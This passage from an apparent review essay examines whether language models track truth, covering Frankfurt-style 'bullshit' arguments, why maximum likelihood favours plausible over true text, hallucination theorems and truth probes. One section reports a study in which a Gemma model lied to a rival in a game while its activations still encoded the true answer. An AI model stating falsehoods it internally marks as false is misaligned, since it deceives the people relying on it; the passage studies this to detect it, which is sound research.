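| Bluffing student | Only on easy questions | Mostly not | Not during the exam | No |
| Frozen language model | Mostly, on well-documented subjects | Partly, to facts from before its training ended | No, for later changes in the world | Disputed |
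| Same model with web search | More so on recent facts | Yes, where it finds and uses a current source | Sometimes | Disputed |

Like the encyclopaedia, the frozen model preserves what people had found out by a certain date. If neither covers a subject, the encyclopaedia has no entry, but the model may still produce a fluent answer, which makes it more like the student.

The student is the only one of the six who clearly fits Frankfurt's description. If the examiner handed him the book, he could look up the answer and correct himself while still caring only about his grade. So corrective control doesn't require caring about truth, and the doctors of 1750 show that caring doesn't guarantee it.

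### Who heads the government?

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in June, when Dahl is prime minister of a certain country. Someone asks the model who heads that country's government, and it answers "Dahl". The answer is true, but whether it tracks the truth depends on what the model would answer in other circumstances.

First, suppose Dahl's rival Moreno had won the last election, two years before training ended. Newspapers, official websites and encyclopaedias would then have named Moreno, the training data would have included those texts, and the model would almost certainly have answered "Moreno". In the actual case, the model would still have answered "Dahl" if a few of the articles had been missing. If the method is "train a model on the available text and ask it", the answer meets both of Nozick's amended conditions.

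If the method is instead "ask the model with exactly these weights", the answer fails condition 3, because the same weights would still produce "Dahl" however the election had gone. But describing the method this way includes the evidence in it, which is Barrington's mistake. By the same standard, nobody who remembers the prime minister's name knows it, because a brain in the same state would produce the same name. The broader description of the method is fairer, and under that description a frozen model's answers are sometimes sensitive to facts.

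This sensitivity has limits. If Moreno had taken office a week before training ended, most of the text would still have named Dahl, and so would the model. If state censors had forced every newspaper to keep naming Dahl, the model's answer would have depended on what the censors required rather than on who held office. And if the question were about the mayor of a small town, the training text might mention the mayor so rarely that the model would give a plausible local surname regardless of who held the office.

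If Moreno replaces Dahl in September, after training has ended, the frozen model still answers "Dahl". Taking the most common of ten answers also gives "Dahl", because all ten have the same source. A well-trained model may add that its information ends in June, which is useful to the reader but doesn't supply the new name.

A user can tell the model that Moreno became prime minister last week. The model may then answer correctly for the rest of the conversation, but it loses the correction when the session ends unless the system stores it. Even within the conversation, if the model would have accepted any name the user offered, its answer depends on the user and only indirectly on who is prime minister.

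With web search, the system can find a recent article and answer "Moreno". This makes its answer sensitive to the current fact, but corrective control requires more than search. Reynolds lists ways retrieval can fail, such as using an out-of-date index or returning a passage that resembles the question without answering it. A system that finds an old page naming Dahl will give the wrong answer with a citation. If it finds both the old page and a new article, it has to detect the conflict, compare the dates and change its draft. A second copy of the same model may not help as a checker if it also defaults to "Dahl" and ignores the dates.

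### The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

In the 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's idea to language models. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, these should reflect its design, which is to produce likely, human-sounding text, so it still doesn't intend to convey truths. The paper grants that true sentences may be more likely than false ones, so ChatGPT may be right more often than chance. But human bullshitters often are too, because some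 truth makes bullshit more convincing. The paper also doubts that connecting a model to a database helps much, since the model writes its queries the same way it writes everything else and uses the results to make its reply more convincing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, which involves seeming to be a normal conversation partner with beliefs and purposes. If having this function amounts to having an intention, then ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is doing. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

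Some critics reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They argue that the same process produces both true and false answers.

### Indifference without a mind

In *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, Fisher argues that attributing indifference to something that isn't an agent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Fisher adds that even if indifference is just the absence of an attitude, a bullshitter also has to say something, which normally requires an intention. For example, stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" haven't greeted anyone.

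The argument is too broad if it relies on ChatGPT having no intentions. A telephone speaking clock has no intentions and produces sentences for people who want information, so by the same reasoning it would be a soft bullshitter, even though it is accurate to the second. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that engineers designed the clock to be accurate and ChatGPT to be convincing, but then their argument would depend on the designers' aims rather than on ChatGPT's lack of intentions.

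The designers' objective doesn't settle the matter either. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, but it produced eyes that respond to where things are, because animals that saw badly left fewer offspring. Pretraining penalises a network only for predicting text badly, and keeping track of what a text describes may be a good way to predict it. Reynolds cites Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in a board game and developed an internal representation of the board along the way. He warns that this is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position. What larger models represent about truth and falsehood is an empirical question, which nobody can answer by reading off the training objective. (The same goes for good intentions, since a company could sincerely aim for accuracy and still build a system that lacks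 it.)

Fisher agrees with Hicks and his co-authors that language models resemble human bullshitters, but avoids the question of whether models have minds by looking at how they produce answers. On Fisher's definition, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a request for facts without first assessing whether the answer is true. Fisher thinks that, as far as anyone knows, unconstrained next-word prediction fits this definition, but that systems can be built to avoid this. A system can compare a draft with online sources before the user sees it, pass a calculation to other software, or give the user a retrieved statement instead of a freely generated one.

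In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident Fisher had never heard of. ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. This is an anecdote about an old system, and Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories afterwards, but it illustrates the difference a check would make.

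But Fisher's standard is easy to satisfy, because it requires neither good sources nor true answers. Even a system that assessed its answers and released only the ones it judged false would not be bullshitting, though it might be doing something close to lying. A developer could therefore eliminate mindless bullshitting and still have a system that is usually wrong.

The Frankfurt view faults the system for not caring about the facts, while Reynolds argues that the relevant facts have no way to affect its answer. His diagnosis is more useful for predicting performance because it suggests which errors a given tool will fix. Adding a search engine should help the system name the prime minister but not give someone's blood-pressure reading, whether or not the system cares about the facts.

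### The sense the argument needs

Premise 3 of the plausibility argument is that language-model systems don't track truth, and premise 4 is that human-level performance in every domain requires tracking truth. The conclusion follows only if "track truth" means the same thing in both premises.

If tracking truth means caring about truth, premise 3 may well be correct, but premise 4 has little support. Thermometers and speaking clocks work without caring about truth. Caring does seem to make people better scientists, because they go on looking for errors when nobody has asked them to. But the science improves through the habit of finding and fixing errors, and a system might have that habit without caring about truth.

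If tracking truth means reliability, premise 4 is hard to deny, since a doctor who is usually wrong is not performing well. But premise 3 is then false for the many subjects on which models already give mostly true answers. A defender of the argument can predict that models will be unreliable on other subjects, but would need to explain why, and the explanation would have to rely on one of the other senses of tracking truth.

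Sensitivity is closest to the wording of premise 3. The prime minister example shows that a frozen model has some sensitivity to well-documented facts, and that web search extends it to current ones. But many jobs require more than sensitivity. A doctor's first diagnosis may depend on the facts in the right way and still be wrong, and much of the doctor's skill lies in noticing when the treatment isn't working.

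The argument is strongest when tracking truth means corrective control. Programmers, engineers and historians all start with partly wrong answers and improve them by checking test results, measurements or documents, so it is plausible that human-level performance in some domains requires the same ability. In mathematics, the check can be a proof, which requires no observation of the world. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about which checks a system can have. A defender needs one domain where people succeed by correcting their errors and a language-model system could not get comparable control. Pretraining's reward for plausible text doesn't show that such a domain exists, because the checks can come from outside the pretrained model. Experiments are needed to determine how well current systems use such checks, especially over long tasks.

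## Why the most likely text need not be true

The first two premises of the plausibility argument are that training rewards plausible text and that plausibility and truth come apart. Both concern pretraining, and the rule behind pretraining fits on one line. Let *p* be the distribution of text that the training documents come from, and *p̂* the distribution that the model has learned. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

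L(*p̂*) = E[−log *p̂*(*x*)], where *x* follows *p*.

The loss is the average penalty the model incurs on a document. Statisticians call the method maximum likelihood, because reducing the loss makes the training text more probable under the model. The loss is lowest when *p̂* equals *p*, so a perfect model would produce each sentence as often as people write it in the same context, whether or not the sentence is true.

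Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the words "A goldfish remembers things for" continue with "months", which is correct, and 30% continue with "seconds". A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives "months" a probability of 99% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 whenever a document says "seconds". Training reduces loss, so further training would make the second model less accurate. Always choosing the most probable word would still give the right answer here, but it would give the wrong answer every time if the proportions were reversed.

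*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) shows that, on questions with two possible answers, a model with lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 on each of three questions. It gets all three wrong, with an average loss of 0.71. A second model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. It gets two right, but its average loss is 1.98, so maximum likelihood selects the first model.

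### When prediction favours the truth

The objective still often favours true statements, partly because people who get a fact right all give the same answer, while people who get it wrong often disagree. If 60 of 100 writers give the correct date of a battle and the other 40 each give a different wrong date, the correct date is 60 times as probable as any of the wrong ones.

Another reason is that a truth may help to predict many other statements. The rule for carrying digits covers all million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so a model that learns it doesn't have to memorise each sum. Similarly, a model that has learned that Einstein was born in 1879 can predict his age in any year of his life that a biography mentions. With the wrong birth year, it would incur a penalty on many documents that never state that year.

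This pressure is weaker when there is less to compress. Lopez-Paz cites work showing that a network can learn to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly and still fail on four-digit ones. There are only 64 pairs of three-digit binary numbers (counting those that start with zero), so memorizing the answers gives as low a loss as learning the rule. False theories can also compress a lot of data. Newton's mechanics is false, strictly speaking, but its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of relativity at everyday speeds.

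### Misconceptions and fiction

Lopez-Paz argues that likely statements can be false, since a lie becomes probable if enough documents repeat it, and that unlikely ones can be true, since improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery. The second point is weaker because a good predictor correctly gives the winning ticket a low probability before the draw and a high one after reading the winning numbers. The problem arises when a system has little evidence and states the most probable option as a fact, for example by telling a patient with a rare disease that he has a common one.

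The training data also includes novels, so a model has to predict their impossible poisons and imaginary streets. If a thriller got its toxicology wrong, a model that predicted accurate toxicology would have a higher loss than one that predicted the novelist's mistakes.

The best-known evidence about misconceptions comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested, from the GPT-3 generation, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although size improved performance on other language tasks. Lin and colleagues had expected this if models learn false answers from their training text, because a model that imitates the text better also reproduces more of its mistakes.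 They suggested that training on objectives other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger.

The relationship with size has since reversed. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. This gives some support to Lin and colleagues' suggestion, because these later models had extensive post-training. It doesn't show that training for maximum likelihood now favours true answers. The questions have been public since 2021, so later models may also have been trained on them.

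It is also unclear what a high score on TruthfulQA means. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA*, an aggregator's table, lists 81.88 for Qwen3-235B and 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in May 2026. But TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A score of about 80 is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which version was used. The replacement, which offers two answers per question, has a similar weakness. An audit called *judging by the cover* found that six surface features, including an answer's length and how much hedging it contains, help separate its true answers from its false ones.

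So TruthfulQA is good evidence that imitation can teach falsehoods, but poor evidence about how truthful today's systems are. Lin and colleagues looked for questions with plausible but false answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often plausible answers are false in general.

### Errors from error-free text

Models copy misconceptions from their training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked how often a pretrained model would produce falsehoods if its training text contained none. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI.

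They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*. They then set the model a different task, which they call "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in *p*, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 relates the two tasks:

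err ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the total probability the real distribution gives them.

The proof covers two kinds of mistake. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|*E*|, while the same error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to the misclassification rate. If the model classifies valid texts as errors, it gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model must still give the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the real distribution does, and most of it has to go to errors.

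For example, a model might be asked for Mia's birthday when its training sample doesn't mention her. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information about her birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ = 0, the theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, on the model's error rate when it generates a date. The actual rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same percentage.

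The model could avoid all error by answering "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as valid. But if the training text usually states birthdays, a model that always abstained would have a high loss and a δ near 1, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ isn't zero, the model could reduce its loss by rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to state birthdays about as often as the training text does, even for people it has no information about.

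### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing one is no help with another. Let *N* be the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples that answer a question the data answer only once. If each question has at least |*E*| wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

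Suppose 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong dates, and calibration is perfect. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, which is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. The lower bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues round this kind of case to 20%, which is reasonable for large datasets. With only a million examples the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

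The singletons matter in the theorem because they indicate how many birthdays a model has never seen. The model can still get the singletons themselves right, since it can memorise a birthday it has seen once. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on it. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data and guesses the rest at random. In the birthday example above, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18.0% is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

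The 20% is also a share of examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples covered 4 million famous people 20 times each, 20 million of the 24 million people in the data would be singletons. The error rate weights questions about each person by how often that person appears in the data, so a famous person counts for more than a singleton.

The theorem depends on several idealisations:

- The training text contains no errors.
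- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- Users ask the same questions in the same proportions as the training data.

Kalai and colleagues call the last of these assumptions unrealistic, but expect error rates to be higher without it. The assumption that facts are independent matters more. Many facts that a document states only once follow from others. A model may get 48,213 + 9,377 right without ever having seen that sum, so the singleton rate doesn't apply to all knowledge.

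Models also make mistakes where the theorem predicts none. Book and article references usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, but fabricated references are a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the facts poorly, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They illustrate this with an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it comes before those two words. If each is correct half the time, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

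These results support premise 2 more strongly than the examples of lies and misconceptions do, because they show that even perfectly true training text leads to plausible falsehoods. They give much less support to the conclusion about human-level performance. A person who has never heard of Mia doesn't know her birthday either, but can say so, and post-training can teach a model to do the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that a post-trained model *should* be poorly calibrated in their sense, since it should abstain more often than abstentions appear in the training text. They deny that hallucination is "an inherent LLM deficiency" and blame its persistence partly on tests that reward guessing.

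The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) claims that its analysis also covers reasoning models and models with search. This is true of Theorem 1, which holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. But a system that finds Mia's birthday online can tell the valid date from the others, so its misclassification rate falls, and so does the bound. If nobody has published her birthday, search can't help, and the only good answer is still "I don't know".

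### The proofs that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defend a conclusion that sounds much stronger. They treat a model as a computable function, a procedure a computer can carry out that takes any question and returns an answer. They represent the truth as another function, *f*, which gives the one correct answer to each question. In their terms, a model hallucinates if it disagrees with *f* on at least one question.

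They use Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in rows and all the questions in columns, and fill in the answers. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
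| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong about something. More training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each model after every possible amount of training. The truth *f* is computable, because a computer can work it out by running the models and changing their answers. If questions can have more than two answers, a variant of the construction makes the true answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

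This proof applies to any program that answers every question, whether or not it uses neural networks, next-word prediction or text. That includes an expert system whose rules doctors wrote by hand. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, the proof applies to that person too, so it can't show that language models have a weakness people lack. The proof also defines "truth" as a function constructed to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that the facts of medicine or history have this form.

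Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems that models must get wrong. One is to write out every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 50 there are about 10^15 strings, which is more than a model has time to write. A person couldn't finish either, since writing one string a second would take about 36 million years.

They allow two exceptions, and both matter for premise 3. The first is a model that never answers, since it never hallucinates. The second is a system that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database. Their main theorem doesn't apply to such a system because the proof constructs a truth to contradict answers that are already fixed, and looking up the truth can change the answers. A database frozen together with the model would not help, since it would be part of a larger fixed program.

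Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. A system can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer in use. Suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A system that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

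Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the truth is, enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as low as we like. Their proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in its data with the answer and returns a blank for everything else. Without further assumptions about the questions, its data would have to include nearly all the strings that users might type, and there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of just 20 characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose building the program, but they conclude that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why real models hallucinate and that the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

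This is consistent with Theorem 3. Rote Memorizer succeeds when the training data cover almost every question that users will ask, and the singleton rate estimates how far real data fall short of that coverage.

### Truth as invariance

Lopez-Paz proposes invariance as a better guide to truth than probability. He takes the idea partly from *Invariances* (2001), a later book by Robert Nozick, the philosopher behind the sensitivity condition. Nozick defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all "admissible transformations", roughly the legitimate changes of viewpoint. In special relativity, for example, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the length of a rod but agree about the space-time interval between two events, so Nozick would call the interval objective but not the length.

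Lopez-Paz applies this to text with the example sentence "The capital of France is Berlin". If a developer adds enough copies of it to the training data, a model will predict "Berlin". But a careful person wouldn't believe it unless they also found it in encyclopaedias and newspapers and heard it from teachers. Maximum likelihood treats a thousand copies of one article as a thousand observations, whereas the invariance test should count them as one source.

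Lopez-Paz also gives a statistical example. Suppose rainfall determines the level of a river, and the level determines how many residents complain. We want to predict the level in several towns, some with much more variable weather than others. In his equations, the best formula based on rainfall alone is the same in every town. Adding complaints improves the predictions for any one town, but the best formula then changes from town to town. In a town with noise level *e* = 1, rainfall and complaints each get a weight of 0.5, while at *e* = 3 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Minimising the error on the training data favours using both. The invariant formula, which uses only the cause, rainfall, fits those data less well but works in new towns.

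Lopez-Paz suggests how a language model could apply this idea when answering a question. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer, then answers from each one, and finally extracts what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should abstain.

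He reports no test of this procedure. He helped develop an earlier method for training classifiers on the same principle, and there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training. He also acknowledges that different prompts to one model aren't independent sources, so the procedure can't reveal errors that run through the whole training corpus. This is a serious limitation because widespread misconceptions are errors of this kind. For example, the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory could appear in a model's answers whatever persona, discipline or language the prompt specifies. Catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the corpus, such as an experiment on goldfish.

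Invariance also depends on which changes count as admissible. The name of a country's prime minister varies with the date, but it is still a fact on any given date. Nozick thought that scientists discover the admissible changes along with the facts, and Lopez-Paz agrees that nobody can list these changes in advance. Invariance is therefore far from a complete definition of truth, but it is still sound practical advice to look for independent sources and to distrust answers that change with the wording.

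### The argument that prediction requires modelling the facts

Lopez-Paz writes that "Paris is the capital of France" is "probable because it is true". The best argument on the other side also starts from this remark. People write about a world that exists independently of them, so facts about it help determine which words come next. A network that has to predict those words well enough will end up modelling the facts.

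Training can strongly favor a model that works out the facts behind a text. Suppose a bank statement lists twenty transactions and ends with a four-digit balance. A model that has learned only what balances look like must spread its probability over about 10,000 numbers, for a loss of about 9.2 nats. A model that adds up the transactions has a loss close to zero. Much the same applies to the result of a chemical reaction in a lab report, or to the next move in an annotated chess game. Learning familiar phrases reduces the loss quickly at first, but after that, much of the remaining loss is in words that depend on what happened.

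Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, had a proof that observations alone can't answer questions about causes. Lopez-Paz reports that after the release of GPT-3.5, Pearl realised he had overlooked the possibility that the training text contains causal information, which a model can cite. This doesn't show that the model can work out causes for itself, but most people also know only second-hand that smoking causes cancer.

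By this argument, modelling the facts would reduce the loss, but training may not find a model that does so. Networks often learn shortcuts instead. In one of Lopez-Paz's examples, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground and memorises the few training pictures that don't fit. It then fails on new pictures of cows on a beach. Supporters of the "scaling hypothesis" reply that with enough data, every combination would appear in training and the shortcuts would stop working. Lopez-Paz answers that new situations keep arising that no dataset contains. Both sides are probably right about some cases. More pictures of cows on beaches would fix the classifier, but text written before an election can't include its result.

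A language model can also learn a fact and still be trained to write a falsehood about it. To predict text as well as possible, a model has to capture both how long goldfish remember things and which writers get this wrong. It should continue a biology paper with "months" and a joke about goldfish with "seconds". The training objective favours the falsehood whenever the context makes it more likely.

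## Whether models represent the difference between true and false

A model that has to continue both biology papers and jokes about goldfish would benefit from an internal record of which answer is true. Researchers can look for such a record, because anyone can download the weights of an open model and read its internal state while it processes a sentence. What they find may support any of these claims:

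- The information is present: an observer can tell from the model's internal state whether a statement is true.
- The model uses the information: its answer would change if that part of its internal state changed.
- The model says what the information indicates: it doesn't assert statements that its internal state marks as false.

A model can contain information about whether a statement is true without using it, just as a sound recording contains information about the speaker's age that the recorder doesn't use. The information still matters for the plausibility argument, because a model that has it only needs to learn to report it, whereas a model without it needs new data, more working time or a tool.

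### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from one such list whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes as follows:

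1. Collect statements whose truth is known. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the activations of one layer at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the average activations, so that the numbers express how each sentence differs from a typical one.
4. Using 70% of the sentences, find a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers that makes the weighted sum high for true sentences and low for false ones.
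5. Test the probe on the other 30%.

The probe estimates the probability that the sentence is true as 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)), where *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.9 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum *w*·*h* would be 1.5 and the estimate 82%. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises the estimate.

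Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe that scores every false statement higher than every true one gives 0.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found directions like this without using labels for which answers were true. A year later, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on labelled statements and reported that the probes also worked on topics and sentence structures outside the training data. Both results encouraged the idea that a model has a general internal representation of truth, which its output sometimes doesn't match.

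### What a probe might measure instead

A probe could succeed just by detecting the words in the sentences. To check this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes depend on something the model learned in training.

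A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might still be detecting something other than truth. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a probe trained on sentences about cities could be measuring how familiar the pairing is. Negated sentences help to separate truth from familiarity, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though the pairing is unfamiliar. Popular misconceptions are harder to deal with. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. A good test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and check how it classifies the misconception that goldfish forget everything within seconds. Training and testing a probe on TruthfulQA wouldn't be enough, because the probe could exploit shortcuts in the benchmark's multiple-choice versions.

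A probe can also detect the answer that the situation calls for instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model is given a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally that number but tell a rival the other one. In conversations with an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. When Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma model that lied to rivals every time, its average AUROC was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. This is a clear case of a model that contains the true answer and states the false one, though an easy one, since the prompt contains the number and the model may have just kept a copy.

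Most probes have only two categories, true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several of these on statements that were neither, and the probes often confidently classified them as true or false. Probes with a third category did much better.

### Negation

The best-known criticism of the early probes came from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested a non-linear probe from 2023 on negated versions of the statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20% in their test. A probe that measures truth should also work on negated statements, so this one can hardly have been measuring truth.

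Later work suggests that the fault was mostly in the probes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on sentences without "not" were nearly perfect on such sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. A probe that measured whether the city and country match would produce this result, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the city or country. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

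Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on sentences without negation worked on negated sentences more often in larger and newer models. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. They also probed the 8B model at layer 12 or 13, and Poulis and colleagues found that activations at layer 12 still mix truth with whether the sentence contains "not". Some failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to weaker models may therefore come from the choice of layer.

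In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained new probes on the negated sentences, and a non-linear probe did as well on them as on the original sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann were right about the probe they tested, but their result is no longer good evidence that the information is missing from the model.

### New kinds of question

Negation changes only one word. Other tests measure whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on a very different kind. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B using statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The table shows some of the harder transfers.

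| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step sums | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting among five cities | The same | 0.82 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Ordinary true and false statements | Answers changed to agree with the user | About 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |

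The counting task uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Poulis and colleagues read the activations before the model writes anything, when it may not have computed the answer yet. Similarly, a person can't tell at a glance whether "(37 × 15) − (12 × 8) = 459" is true. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about systems that write out their reasoning. Poulis and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no models above 9 billion parameters.

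Probes trained on simple facts can improve a model's answers to trivia questions. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. Their probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. That works out to rejecting about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones, which is useful, but the probe still accepted most of the wrong answers.

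Researchers disagree about whether models have one truth direction or many. Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using three small models and seven sets of questions. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions worked on other trivia sets, but not on biology or mathematics. Training on six sets and testing on the seventh didn't fix this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models and found that most were nearly at right angles to each other.

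Ying and colleagues reply that poor transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction, because a probe trained on one subject may mix a general direction with a specialised one. A single probe trained on all their kinds of statement did about as well on each as the specialised probes. The logic is sound, but this probe had seen examples of every kind. Anyone who wants to check a model's claims on a new subject needs a probe that works without such examples, and that is the test Azizian and colleagues' probes failed. (They used much smaller models, so size may explain part of the difference.)

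Wording also affects how well true statements can be told apart from false ones. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score can't be due to a probe never having seen that kind of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three of their methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and got worse as the text became less like ordinary English. The decline was just as steep for facts that the model got right on a benchmark, and by one measure it was steepest in the largest of the ten models.

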